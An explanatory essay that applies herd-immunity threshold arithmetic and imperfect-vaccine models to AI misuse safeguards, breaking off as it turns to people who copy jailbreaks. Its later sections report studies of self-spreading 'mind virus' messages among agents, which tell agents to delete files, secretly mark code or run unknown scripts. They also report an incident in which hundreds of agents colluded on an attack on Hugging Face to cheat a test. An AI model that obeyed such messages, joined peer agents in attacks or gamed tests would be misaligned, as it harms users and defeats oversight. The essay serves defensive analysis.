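# Leaky and therapeutic safeguards against AI misuse: how much of the deployed fleet must carry them

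## Herd immunity and AI safeguards: the background

Herd immunity is the protection a population has against an infectious disease when many of its members are immune. Epidemiologists use the idea to calculate how many people a vaccination campaign has to reach before an epidemic starts to shrink. Companies that build AI systems face a similar question about when safeguards against misuse will make it die down rather than continue at a lower level. Each safeguard, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a cyberattack, covers only some of the AI systems in use and works only some of the time.

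The share of a population that must be vaccinated against a disease depends on how many new infections each infection causes. The same reasoning applies to AI only if one act of misuse tends to cause others, which is far from obvious and needs separate evidence. The arithmetic is the same for both, but it is easier to follow for a disease.

### The reproduction number and the threshold

Fine, Eames and Heymann (2011), in *Herd Immunity*, define the basic reproduction number, R0, as the number of secondary cases that a typical infectious person causes when everyone else is susceptible. In their example, R0 is 4, so one case leads to 4 cases, and those 4 lead to 16.

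Suppose now that a vaccine completely protects a share f of the population, and that the protected people are scattered at random. An infected person still meets R0 people closely enough to pass the infection on. On average, f × R0 of them are immune, and there the infection stops. The other (1 − f) × R0 catch it. This smaller average is the effective reproduction number, R:

R = R0 × (1 − f)

While R is above 1, each round of cases is larger than the last and the epidemic grows. Below 1, each round is smaller and the epidemic dies out. The dividing line is the coverage at which R equals exactly 1, written f*:

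R0 × (1 − f*) = 1

1 − f* = 1/R0

f* = 1 − 1/R0

The unprotected share of the population must be no larger than 1/R0, so that an infected person, who would otherwise infect R0 people, infects no more than one on average. With an R0 of 4, at least three quarters of the population must be immune.

The table below gives the threshold for three illustrative values of R0, and the value of R when half or three quarters of the population is protected.

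| R0 | Threshold coverage f* | R at 50% coverage | R at 75% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 67% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 80% | 2.5 | 1.25 |

Protecting half the population ends an epidemic with an R0 of 1.5, but with an R0 of 5 cases still more than double each round. The threshold rises quickly at first and then flattens. Going from an R0 of 1.5 to 3 doubles the coverage needed, while going from 3 to 5 adds only 13 percentage points. If R0 is below 1, infections die out without any vaccine and no threshold applies.

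Crossing the threshold does not stop an epidemic at once. When R is below 1, a single case leads on average to 1 + R + R² + …, or 1/(1 − R), cases in total, counting itself. That is 2 cases at an R of 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. Bullen, Heriot and Jamrozik (2023), in *Herd immunity, vaccination and moral obligation*, likewise note that in a large population many people still fall ill after R drops just below 1. They also doubt that the difference between an R of 0.99 and one of 1.01 matters much in itself. After ten rounds of transmission, a population with 1,000 current cases would have about 904 at the lower value and about 1,105 at the higher. Cases start to fall once coverage passes the threshold, but they fall quickly only when coverage is well beyond it.

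### What the formula assumes

The derivation is short because it makes several simplifying assumptions. It assumes that contact is random, so that an infected person meets immune people in proportion to their share of the population. If unvaccinated people mostly meet one another, each infected person among them infects more than (1 − f) × R0 others on average, and the infection can persist in their group even when coverage in the whole population is above the threshold. The formula also assumes that everyone has the same number of contacts and the same susceptibility. It treats protection as complete, whereas real vaccines fail in several ways, each with its own effect on the coverage needed. Finally, it assumes that immunity does not fade, the pathogen does not evolve, and people's behavior does not change with the seasons.

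Researchers estimate R0 from the early phase of particular epidemics, and different estimation methods give widely different values. R0 also differs between populations and, as Bullen and colleagues point out, reflects the hosts and their surroundings as much as the microbe. For this reason, they distinguish between the predicted threshold, which comes from a model, and the observed threshold, which is the share of immune people at which R actually falls below 1 in a given place and time.

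Specialists have objected to the simple threshold for almost as long as it has existed. Fine and colleagues cite a 1971 paper by Fox and others which argued that public health should not rely on it, because real populations are too varied. Fine and colleagues advise managers of vaccination programmes to be wary of target thresholds and to aim for 100% coverage, knowing that they will fall short, in the hope of passing the real threshold. The formula is still useful as a first approximation. It shows which quantities matter and roughly how they trade off, and modellers can then replace each assumption with a more realistic one.

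### Three meanings of "herd immunity"

The term "herd immunity" causes confusion because people use it to mean three different things. It can mean the threshold, the share of a population that is immune (whether or not that share reaches the threshold), or the indirect benefit that people without immunity get from having immune people around them.

A population can easily have herd immunity in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose a disease has an R0 of 3 and 60% of the population is immune. Herd immunity in the sense of the immune share is 60%, but the population does not have herd immunity in the sense of the threshold, which is 67%. The unprotected 40% already benefit, because each case leads to 1.2 others instead of 3.

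The indirect benefit can be large. Pneumococcal and *Haemophilus* infections can cause meningitis in young children. Fine and colleagues report that after health services introduced conjugate vaccines against these infections, people too old to have had the vaccine accounted for between one third and two thirds of the total fall in disease in some populations. This happened because the vaccines also kept the bacteria from settling in the noses of vaccinated children, who then had less to pass on. Fine and colleagues stress that the indirect benefit comes entirely from a vaccine's effect on transmission.

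*The great balancing debate* (Robertson, 2025), a history of herd immunity, finds that shifts between such meanings contributed to the disputes over Covid-19 policy. In March 2020, an adviser to the British government spoke of managing the "acquisition of herd immunity" through infection. That October, the head of the World Health Organization described herd immunity as a concept used for vaccination and tied to reaching a threshold.

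*Global control of COVID-19* (Eslava-Schmalbach, Rosero and Garzón-Orjuela, 2021) traces the term "herd immunity" to a 1918 publication by the American veterinary scientist Potter on contagious abortion in cows, while *Herd Immunity*, by the British Society for the History of Medicine, traces it to a 1917 report by Potter and Adolph Eichhorn. The bacteriologists Topley and Wilson studied herd immunity in the laboratory in *The Spread of Bacterial Infection. The Problem of Herd-Immunity* (1923). In one experiment, they kept mice in cages of thirty, with a different proportion immunised in each, and moved pairs of infected mice from cage to cage so that every group ran the same risk. Over 120 days the infection killed 70% of the mice in the cage with no immunised animals and none in the cage where all were immunised. Where half were immunised, it killed 53% of the mice, including 40% of the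 immunised ones, so the degree of immunity that was enough among equally resistant mice was not enough among susceptible ones.

Topley and Wilson thought their experiments were too few for firm conclusions, but they ended with a question that bears directly on partial safeguards. Given a fixed total amount of resistance, is it better to make some individuals highly resistant and leave the others exposed, or to give everyone a little? The threshold formula, which Smith and Dietz worked out in the 1970s, gives the number of fully immune individuals a population needs, but it doesn't cover populations in which everyone is half protected.

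### Deployments, incidents and the fleet

When the arithmetic of herd immunity is applied to AI, a deployment corresponds to a person and a misuse incident corresponds to an infection. A deployment is one installation or hosted service of an AI system that people or other programs can use, such as a company's public chatbot or a copy of a downloadable model running on someone's own server. The fleet is all the deployments in use at a given time, and a safeguard's coverage is the share of the fleet that carries it. A misuse incident is one occasion on which somebody successfully uses an AI system to do harm, so an attempt that the system blocks does not count.

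In this analogy, a deployment corresponds to a person, an incident to an infection, and a safeguard to a vaccine. R0 becomes the average number of further incidents that one incident causes when no deployment has the safeguard. An incident might cause others if, for example, the person responsible posts the prompt that worked and other people copy it.

The kind of result a safeguard can deliver depends on the size of R0. Suppose a perfect safeguard covers 80% of the fleet and misusers pick deployments at random. If incidents never lead to other incidents, the safeguard prevents 80% of them and the remaining 20% continue indefinitely. There is no threshold, and each extra point of coverage prevents the same number of incidents. If instead each incident would lead to three more in an unprotected fleet, 80% coverage lowers R to 0.6. New chains still start occasionally, but they end after an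 average of 2.5 incidents. At 50% coverage, R would be 1.5, and chains could grow until something else limited them. These figures are illustrative and not based on measurements of AI misuse.

Little has been published comparing herd immunity with AI safeguards, though some papers come close. *Interactive Alignment* (2026), which treats AI safety as a property of whole populations of interacting agents, lists epidemiology among the fields to learn from and calls it promising to study which insights carry over and where the analogies fail. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) applies the threshold formula itself to a different problem, the contamination of training data with text written by other AI models. With a baseline R0 of 2.62, it calculates that about 62% of models would have to train on clean data for the contamination to recede. The formula suits that problem fairly well because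 contaminated text passes from one model into the training data of the next, whereas misuse has no such built-in route and depends on people to spread it.

### The main safeguards against misuse

Two surveys cover most of the kinds of safeguard that developers rely on: the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks by an international group of experts, and the Frontier Model Forum's issue brief on biological misuse. The Forum is an association of leading AI developers.

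Refusal training uses examples and human ratings to teach a model to decline harmful requests. It changes the model's behavior but doesn't remove its ability to fulfill those requests, so a cleverly worded prompt (a "jailbreak") or some further training can make it comply.

Input and output filters are separate programs that check what a user asks and what the model answers, and block whatever looks dangerous. A user can sometimes get past them by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts.

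Account checks and bans target the user instead of the text. The developer verifies users' identities before giving them access to certain capabilities, watches for suspicious patterns of use, and closes the accounts of people who abuse the service. Someone with a stolen identity can get past the identity check.

Usage limits restrict how much a user can get from a system, or how quickly. One version, which the Frontier Model Forum still classes as experimental, covertly slows or degrades answers to a user who keeps probing for weapons information.

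Some safeguards aim to remove a model's dangerous abilities by removing the knowledge behind them. Developers can leave hazardous material, such as certain virology papers, out of the training data, or try to suppress what a model has already learned, which is called "unlearning". Filtering the data has shown promise even for models that anyone can download and modify, but modest effort may be enough to reverse unlearning.

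None of these comes near the complete protection the simple formula assumes. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions one crowd-sourcing project that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. It also notes that attacks succeed less often than they used to, but still at a relatively high rate, and suggests that developers may need to layer several safeguards to prevent some kinds of harm.

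The safeguards also differ in where they sit. Refusal training and the removal of knowledge are part of the model, so every copy starts out with them. Filters, account checks and usage limits belong to the service around the model, so a person who downloads the model and runs it privately does so without them. Protection varies even among hosted services. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of the controls that AI companies document, Anthropic runs safety classifiers on its own servers that can stop a response. OpenAI's toolkit for building AI agents supplies a framework for filters but leaves the rules to the customer, and OpenAI's platform does not enforce the company's guidance on verifying users' identities. Because two deployments of the same model can carry quite different safeguards, counting models would be a poor measure of coverage.

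## The ways a vaccine can be imperfect

The threshold formula counts people who are completely immune, but some vaccinated people gain only partial protection, protection that fades, or none at all.

*Imperfect Vaccines and Herd-Immunity to HIV* (McLean and Blower, 1993) compared three ways a vaccine can fall short: in take, degree and duration. Take is the share of vaccinated people in whom the vaccine works at all. Degree is the fraction by which it lowers those people's risk at each exposure. Duration is how long the protection lasts. *Forecasting the Future of HIV Epidemics* (Blower, Schwartz and Mills, 2003) gives the example of a vaccine that takes in 80 of 100 people and protects those 80 in half of their risky encounters, so its efficacy is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

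A vaccine can also change what happens to people who catch the infection despite it. In *Theoretical Assessment of Public Health Impact of Imperfect Prophylactic HIV-1 Vaccines*, Elbasha and Gumel (2006) model two such effects. Vaccinated people who become infected may be less infectious, and their illness may progress more slowly, which is one form of reduced severity.

Most vaccines combine several of these effects. According to Blower and colleagues, the live polio vaccine produces antibodies in the gut, which hinder infection, and antibodies in the blood, which keep the virus from reaching the nerves. The diphtheria vaccine prevents the disease but does not stop people from carrying the bacterium. Influenza vaccines protect very well against life-threatening illness, less well against mild illness, and hardly at all against infection without symptoms.

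### The threshold when protection is partial

Let e be a vaccine's efficacy, the fraction by which it lowers a person's chance of catching the infection, and suppose for now that protection does not fade. Of the R0 people whom a case would otherwise infect, a share f are vaccinated, and the vaccine prevents a fraction e of the infections among them. This leaves

R = R0 × (1 − e × f)

Setting R to 1 gives the threshold coverage:

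1 − e × f* = 1/R0

f* = (1 − 1/R0) / e

Coverage multiplied by efficacy must reach the old threshold. The table below gives the result for the same illustrative values of R0 as before.

| R0 | f* at 100% efficacy | f* at 90% | f* at 70% | f* at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 37% | 48% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 74% | 95% | out of reach |
| 5 | 80% | 89% | out of reach | out of reach |

"Out of reach" means that the formula gives a required coverage above 100%, so R stays above 1 even if everyone is vaccinated. This happens when e is less than 1 − 1/R0. At full coverage R equals R0 × (1 − e), so a vaccine can end an epidemic on its own only if R0 is below 1/(1 − e). That limit is 2 for a vaccine with 50% efficacy, 5 at 80% and 20 at 95%.

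Measles is close to the limit of what vaccination alone can control, even though its vaccine is very good. Plans-Rubió (2020), in *Are the Objectives Proposed by the WHO for Routine Measles Vaccination Coverage ... Sufficient to Achieve Measles Elimination from Europe?*, cites studies in which one dose prevented about 92% of cases and two doses 94% or 95%. A 1991 review put the R0 of measles between 12 and 18, while a later one found estimates from 6 to 60. With 92% protection, vaccinating everyone brings R below 1 only if R0 is below 12.5, so a single dose would fail over most of the 12 to 18 range. With 95% protection, the coverage needed rises from 87.7% at an R0 of 6 to 99.7% at an R0 of 19, and vaccination alone cannot bring R below 1 if R0 is 20 or more.

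The World Health Organization's target for Europe was 95% coverage with two doses. That protects about 90% of people (0.95 × 0.95), which is enough only if R0 is about 10 or less. Plans-Rubió therefore recommends at least 97%. These calculations assume random contact. The WHO used a model in which contact rates varied among school-aged children, so it accepted lower immunity in young children than in teenagers and adults.

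### When vaccinated people also pass on less

The threshold formula needs one more term if vaccinated people who catch the infection pass it on to fewer others. Let i be the fraction by which vaccination lowers their infectiousness, and let Rv be the reproduction number in a population where everyone is vaccinated. Then

Rv = R0 × (1 − e) × (1 − i)

If contact is random, R in a partly vaccinated population is the average of R0 and Rv, weighted by coverage:

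R = (1 − f) × R0 + f × Rv

Setting this to 1 and solving for f gives

f* = (R0 − 1) / (R0 − Rv)

Rose and Andraud (2017) use this version of the formula in *The use of vaccines to control pathogen spread in pig populations*. If a vaccine does not affect infectiousness, Rv is R0 × (1 − e) and the formula reduces to the earlier one. No level of coverage is enough unless Rv is below 1.

Researchers can estimate Rv directly from vaccinated populations without knowing how much the vaccine lowers susceptibility and how much it lowers infectiousness. Rose and Andraud describe two Dutch field studies of Aujeszky's disease, a viral infection of pigs. In sow herds vaccinated every four months, the reproduction number was 0.7, so outbreaks stayed small. In pigs raised for meat, it was 3.5 after one injection and 1.5 after two, still high enough for the disease to spread. Rose and Andraud warn that laboratory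 trials can overstate what a vaccine achieves on farms, where pigs often have several infections at once and staff may vaccinate them badly.

*Effect of vaccination on household transmission of SARS-CoV-2 Delta variant of concern* estimates a vaccine's effects on susceptibility and infectiousness separately, using data from 24,693 Danish households in 2021. Vaccination reduced susceptibility by 61% and the infectiousness of vaccinated cases by 31%. If the effects multiply, transmission in a fully vaccinated population would be 0.39 × 0.69, or 27%, of its original level. With an R0 of 3, for example, the effect on susceptibility alone would require an impossible 109% coverage to stop sustained spread, while the two effects together would require 91%.

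Lower infectiousness can make up for much of a vaccine's weakness in preventing infection. In *Model-based evaluation of the impact of prophylactic vaccination applied to Ebola epidemics*, Potluri, Kumar and colleagues (2022) simulated one vaccine that cut the risk of infection by 90% and another that cut it by only 30%. They assumed that vaccinated people who still caught Ebola were half as infectious, which makes the combined reduction in transmission 95% for the better vaccine and 65% for the weaker one. In a simulation of the 2014 epidemic in Sierra Leone, the better vaccine averted between 33% and 85% of cases, depending on coverage, and the weaker one between 23% and 74%. The result depends heavily on the assumption that vaccination halves infectiousness, and several of the authors worked for the vaccine maker Janssen.

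### Leaky and all-or-nothing vaccines

An efficacy of 60% can describe two different kinds of vaccine. An all-or-nothing vaccine protects 60% of recipients completely and the other 40% not at all. A leaky vaccine lowers every recipient's risk by 60% at each exposure. McLean and Blower call the first a failure of take and the second a failure of degree.

*Vaccine failure mode determines population-level impact of vaccination campaigns during epidemics* (Lee, Nande and colleagues, 2025) shows that both types have the same threshold. While an infection is rare, hardly anyone is exposed twice, so only the average protection matters. The two types differ in their effects once an epidemic is under way and people are exposed repeatedly.

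Suppose that an exposure always infects an unvaccinated person. A person with the leaky vaccine has a 40% chance of having been infected after one exposure, 64% after two and 92% after five. Among people with the all-or-nothing vaccine, 40% are infected at the first exposure and nobody is after that, because the rest are fully immune.

Lee and colleagues simulated an epidemic with an R0 of 2.5, in which 90% of the population would catch the infection without a vaccine. They also simulated vaccinating half the population beforehand with a vaccine of 60% efficacy. This lowered R to 1.75, which is still high enough for an epidemic. By the end, 50% of the population had caught the infection if the vaccine was all-or-nothing and 63% if it was leaky.

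Lin, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying indirect and direct vaccination effects arising in the SIR model*, give equations for the final size of an epidemic that reproduce both totals and also show who catches the infection:

| | All-or-nothing | Leaky |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated people infected | 29% | 47% |
| Unvaccinated people infected | 71% | 79% |
| Whole population infected | 50% | 63% |

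Most of the difference is among vaccinated people, but unvaccinated people also do worse with the leaky vaccine, because the extra cases expose them more often. Comparing the two groups at the end of the epidemic would also underestimate the leaky vaccine's protection at each exposure. Vaccinated people caught the infection only 41% less often than unvaccinated people, even though the vaccine lowered their risk by 60% each time they were exposed.

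The type of failure matters most when efficacy is around 50%, R0 is high, and vaccination slows the epidemic without ending it. In one scenario modelled loosely on the Omicron wave of Covid-19, with 90% coverage and 50% efficacy, 41% of people caught the infection with a leaky vaccine and 27% with an all-or-nothing one. In another, modelled on Israel's rapid campaign with a vaccine of 90% efficacy, 37% caught it with either type. In every combination Lee and colleagues tried, the all-or-nothing vaccine did at least as well as the leaky one. Ragonnet, Trauer and colleagues (2015), in *Vaccination Programs for Endemic Infections*, found the same for diseases that are always present in a population.

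It is usually hard to tell which type a real vaccine is, because this requires knowing how often each person was exposed. Lee and colleagues cite a study of vaccinated prisoners that used distance as a proxy for exposure, comparing people who shared a cell with an infected prisoner to those who shared only a cell block. The results suggested that protection against Covid-19 was leaky. Lee and colleagues also cite a whooping cough study in which all-or-nothing failure combined with fading immunity fitted the case records better than leakiness did.

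Lee and colleagues find that it makes no difference whether a vaccine's effect is leaky or all-or-nothing if the vaccine only makes people who catch the disease less infectious. The same holds for a vaccine that only makes the illness milder, provided that people catch the disease at most once.

### Protection that wears off

McLean and Blower combined take, degree and duration into a single number, which they called the vaccine's impact. As Blower and colleagues restate it, the formula is

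impact = take × degree × μ / (μ + ω)

Here 1/μ is the average time a person spends at risk, and 1/ω is the average time that protection lasts. For HIV, the time at risk is the period in which a person takes new sexual partners. The model assumes that people get the vaccine once, at the start of that period. The last term is then the share of vaccinated people at risk who still have their protection at any moment. If protection lasts on average as long as the time at risk, the term is one half, and the vaccine has half the impact of one that protects for life.

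Impact takes the place of efficacy in the threshold:

f* = (1 − 1/R0) / impact

The formula makes different flaws comparable. McLean and Blower calculated that an otherwise perfect vaccine whose protection has a half-life of 10 years is only as good as one that gives complete, lifelong protection to 30% of people. The formula gives this result if people stay at risk for about 34 years on average, which is long enough that most vaccinated people spend most of their time unprotected.

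Duration and efficacy can make up for each other only within limits. Blower and colleagues consider a case with an R0 of 2, 10 years at risk and 80% coverage. To end the epidemic, protection would have to last 17 years on average at 100% efficacy and 50 years at 75%. Below 62.5%, even lifelong protection would not be enough, because efficacy multiplied by coverage would fall short of the one half needed.

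The formula assumes that protection fades exponentially, with the same fraction of protected people losing it each year. In a discussion printed with *Imperfect HIV vaccines, the consequences for epidemic control and clinical trials* (1996), a summary of the same model, a participant, Garnett, asked how far the results depended on this assumption. The reply was that the few long trials of other vaccines suggested that immunity either lasts for life or fades roughly exponentially.

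Two vaccines with the same impact have the same threshold but can differ in other ways. Lee and colleagues cite work by Magpantay and others on childhood diseases, in which introducing a leaky vaccine could produce a "honeymoon", a period when infections fell far below their eventual level before rising again. Early results from a vaccination campaign can therefore look better than its long-term results.

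### Milder illness, and two meanings of "leaky"

A vaccine that only makes an illness milder has an e of zero. If milder cases are as infectious as severe ones and last as long, R stays equal to R0 at any coverage, so no threshold exists and the vaccine benefits only the people who receive it.

The efficacy figure from a clinical trial may not reveal this, because trials often count people who fall ill, not people who catch the infection. Matrajt, Eaton and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing vaccine allocation for COVID-19 vaccines*, separate the two steps:

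efficacy against illness = 1 − (1 − e) × (1 − m)

In this formula, m is the fraction by which the vaccine lowers the chance of symptoms in an infected person. Three hypothetical vaccines that each prevent 90% of illness would look identical in a trial that counted only sick people, but their threshold coverage can differ. For a disease with an R0 of 2, the threshold is 56% for a vaccine that works entirely by preventing infection. It is 83% for one that prevents 60% of infections and then prevents symptoms in 75% of the remaining cases. A vaccine that works entirely by preventing symptoms has no threshold.

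Researchers use the word "leaky" in conflicting ways, which obscures this difference. Lee and colleagues, like many others who model epidemics, use it for a vaccine that gives partial protection against infection at each exposure. Read, Baigent and colleagues call a vaccine leaky if vaccinated animals can still transmit the infection (*Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens*, 2015). The vaccines they studied, against Marek's disease in chickens, kept birds alive but let them catch and spread the virus. *A Comparative Review of Veterinary and Human Vaccine Development Strategies* (2026) applies the word to vaccines that reduce signs of disease but don't prevent infection or transmission. Rose and Andraud use it for any vaccine that partly reduces an animal's susceptibility, or how much or how long it sheds a pathogen.

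The modellers' and Marek's meanings of "leaky" have nearly opposite implications for calculating coverage. A vaccine that is leaky in the modellers' sense reduces transmission and can end an epidemic if it is effective enough, but one that is leaky in the Marek's sense may leave transmission unchanged, or raise it by keeping infectious animals alive.

From here on, "leaky" has the modellers' meaning. A leaky safeguard on an AI system lowers the chance that each attempt at misuse succeeds, but not to zero. A therapeutic safeguard leaves that chance unchanged and reduces the harm of an incident. "Therapeutic" also has a narrower medical use, as when Blower and colleagues discuss therapeutic vaccines for people who already have HIV.

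### Epidemics that persist with R below 1

In the simplest models, bringing R below 1 ends an epidemic of any size. R measures how an infection spreads while it is rare and almost everyone is still susceptible. As the infection becomes more common, more of the people an infected person meets have already had it, so each case causes fewer new ones. An infection that cannot sustain itself while rare will therefore also decline if it is already widespread.

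In Elbasha and Gumel's models of imperfect vaccines, an R below 1 stops a few new cases from starting an epidemic, but an epidemic that is already large can continue indefinitely. Mathematicians call this a backward bifurcation. It can happen only if the average case causes more infections when the disease is common than when it is rare.

In their numerical example, the vaccine doesn't prevent infection and only slows the progression to AIDS. People who catch HIV while the vaccine still works remain infectious 1.9 times as long as others. While HIV is rare, the vaccine wears off in most people before they are exposed to the virus, and in the model 15% of new infections occur in people whose vaccine still works. Once HIV is widespread, people catch it sooner, and this share rises to 30%. The average case then stays infectious longer, which makes up for the smaller number of uninfected people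 left to infect.

R in this example is 0.974. With the same vaccine and coverage, the epidemic settles at a steady level if HIV is common enough when vaccination begins, and dies out if it is rarer.

The example proves that persistence is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often to expect persistence. Elbasha and Gumel chose the parameters arbitrarily. R0 is 0.857, so the disease would have died out without the vaccine, which raises R by keeping people infectious for longer. Persistence also requires R to be in the narrow range between 0.9737 and 1, and it no longer occurs if the share of people vaccinated drops from 90% to 80%.

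Elbasha and Gumel show that a disease cannot persist with R below 1 if the vaccine blocks infection completely while its protection lasts. The conditions they derive for their basic model imply the same for a vaccine that only lowers susceptibility, even if its protection is partial and wears off. The danger comes from vaccines that also make the average case spread the disease more as cases increase. With such a vaccine, the coverage that would keep a disease out of a population may be too low to eliminate it once it is established. Health services would then have to push R well below 1, or first reduce the number of cases by other means.

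## Does AI misuse spread from one incident to the next?

A threshold exists only if incidents cause further incidents. AI misuse could spread this way by two routes: a harmful message can pass from one AI agent to another, much as a virus passes between people, or a person can copy someone else's method or example. Much misuse may instead begin each time with one person's own decision. We can infer little about one of these cases from evidence about another, so a single R0 for all AI misuse would mean very little.

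### Messages that pass from one AI agent to another

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions, such as running code or writing files, as well as to answer questions. Agents increasingly work in teams and message one another, so an instruction that one agent accepts can reach others.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested how far such messages spread. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. They engineered several and tried them in two settings.

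In the first setting, six agents shared a software project. The researchers instructed one agent to promote an ideology and allowed it only to send messages. The other five started on ordinary coding tasks. After 30 turns, a separate model classified each agent as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the ideology. Two of the four ideologies, concern for whales and concern for AI welfare, were mostly harmless. The other two called for the supremacy of one country and the supremacy of AI over humans.

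The harmless ideologies spread among nearly all the models tested. AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Even where the ideology spread, teams rarely did serious harm. Agents running Gemini 3 Flash probed the cloud system around them in only 1 of 20 trials, although they more often altered files to preserve the ideology.

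An epidemic requires newly infected agents to infect others, but in this setting the first agent could infect the whole team itself because it could message all five teammates. When the researchers let it reach only one teammate, who could then reach the rest, few agents adopted the ideology.

The second setting tested this with chains of up to ten hand-offs. An infected agent met a fresh one, and each had ten turns to act and exchange messages. The system then erased their conversation, so the idea survived only if the fresh agent had saved it in its files. Agents that had saved it met fresh agents in the next round.

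Some ideologies lasted all ten hand-offs, but many changed on the way. One message began by promoting American dominance and ended as a remark about the agents' dependence on a common type of computer system. It spread just as well after losing its political content. A message can therefore have a reproduction number above 1 while the harm it was meant to do dies out.

Messages that asked for a specific action persisted better as agents passed them on. The researchers tested four, which told agents to advertise a cryptocurrency, secretly mark a user's code, delete a user's files, or run an installation script from an unknown source. All four spread among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 and among those running Gemini 3 Flash. After a small early drop, the success rate stayed roughly constant from one hand-off to the next.

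### How many contacts a message needs

An infected agent's chance of infecting the next one at each meeting depended on where it had saved the message. In 88% of cases, the message was in the file that holds the agent's standing instructions, and these agents infected the next one 55% of the time. The other 12% had saved the message elsewhere and infected the next agent only 17% of the time, mostly because they never brought it up. Overall, about half of all meetings led to a new infection.

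Let p be the chance that one meeting passes the message on, and let c be the number of fresh agents that an infected agent meets while it remains infected. The average number of new infections is then

R0 = c × p

R0 is above 1 when c is greater than 1/p, which is the rule Papadopoulos and colleagues give for exponential spread. If p is 50%, an infected agent must meet more than two others. If p is 17%, it must meet about six. The researchers measured p but chose how many agents met, so their experiments do not give an R0 for any real network, where c might be anything from zero to thousands.

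### Why harmful messages spread less well

A harmful message has to overcome the model's safety training each time it passes to a new agent. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that this amounts to jailbreaking each agent in turn, so defenses against jailbreaks also slow harmful mind viruses. No harmful ideology spread among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5. A message asking agents to leak secrets also failed on that model but had some success on Gemini 3 Flash. The message asking agents to delete files spread on both models because agents took the deletion for useful tidying.

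Resistance varied widely between models, and more capable models were not always more resistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every message, including harmless ones, because it treated self-copying instructions as dangerous in themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly as resistant. GPT-5.4, which had rejected AI supremacy in the coding teams, was about as susceptible to the action messages as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

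Agents with tasks of their own spread the messages less, usually because infected agents worked on those tasks instead of passing the messages on. Agents that believed they were on a social network were less trusting of what they read, which also lowered the infection rate.

The strongest protection was a paragraph in the agents' standing instructions that warned them about self-spreading patterns of thought. It cut infections almost to zero, and it still worked when the researchers tried to develop new messages that could defeat it. In many cases the warned agent also persuaded the infected one to delete the message, so the warning, unlike a vaccine, helped cure another agent as well as protecting the one that carried it.

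The warning's efficacy in the threshold formula is close to 100%. Suppose each infected agent meets five others at random and infects half of them, giving an R0 of 2.5. About 60% of agents would then need the warning. This assumes the warning works as well outside the laboratory, where attackers may have more time and better methods. The researchers focused on two fairly susceptible models and call for harder tests of the defence.

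### Spread among agents outside the laboratory

Other simulations have produced reproduction numbers directly. With 30 agents, *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured early values between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model, and these fell below 1 as uninfected agents ran out. The values depend on how often the simulated agents had contact, which the designers chose. *AgentWorm* (2026) gives much higher figures of 21 to 32, but these are projections that assume each agent has five contacts per round and an infected agent has a 5% chance of being cleaned up in each round. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) illustrates its method with values it states are invented. Nobody appears to have estimated R0 for agents in ordinary use.

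Evidence from real networks suggests that spread is difficult for now. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had tens of thousands of them at its peak. According to a count cited in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 506 posts there within 72 hours contained instructions aimed at AI readers. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts at mind viruses on Moltbook but no sign that any had spread very successfully. They also tried to spread their own messages on a local copy of the site and failed. Unrelated posts diluted the messages, and the agents were more suspicious. Only a version that spread partly as conventional malware had moderate success.

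Attackers also have little reason to rely on contagion today. On a site like Moltbook, one automated account can post to everyone, and in a typical team of coding agents, controlling one agent already gives access to the machine they all share. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect this to change as companies give different agents different permissions, because an attacker may then have to go through other agents to reach the most powerful ones. They add that a widespread infection would be hard to remove, since any agent left infected could reinfect the rest.

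The clearest real case of agents drawing one another into harmful behavior occurred in July 2026, during a hacking test at OpenAI. According to the records studied in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found and used a shared message board, and about 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined. They recognized that the attack was unethical but wanted to help their peers and find ways to cheat on the test.

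We can't calculate an R0 from that striking rate of adoption. The agents read a common board, so one message could reach hundreds of them at once, and the records don't neatly match each recruited agent to the one that recruited it. OpenAI also launched more agents while the board was active, which would have increased participation even if the rate of recruitment stayed constant. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that saw it may have been unusually easy to recruit. He concludes that the strength of the spread is "not yet clear". The incident also wasn't misuse in the usual sense, since no person had directed the agents to attack Hugging Face.

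Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, tested one step of such a process under controlled conditions. They ran four model configurations through 20 scenarios. On normal tasks, the agents took harmful actions in 0 to 5% of cases. When the researchers inserted another agent's unsafe work and told the agent to continue, it did harm in 40 to 95% of cases, 5 to 45 percentage points more than when they asked it directly to do the same harmful thing.

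Agents that almost never start harmful behavior may therefore be quick to continue it. But the researchers placed the unsafe work directly in the agent's own history, a stronger exposure than a message from a stranger. They did not show that affected agents would then affect others, and they say their results do not demonstrate a self-sustaining outbreak.

### People who copy a method or an example

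One person's misuse of AI can lead to another's by showing how to do it or by making it seem worth doing. Someone who posts a working jailbreak passes on a method. News of an attack may inspire imitators even if it reveals no method.

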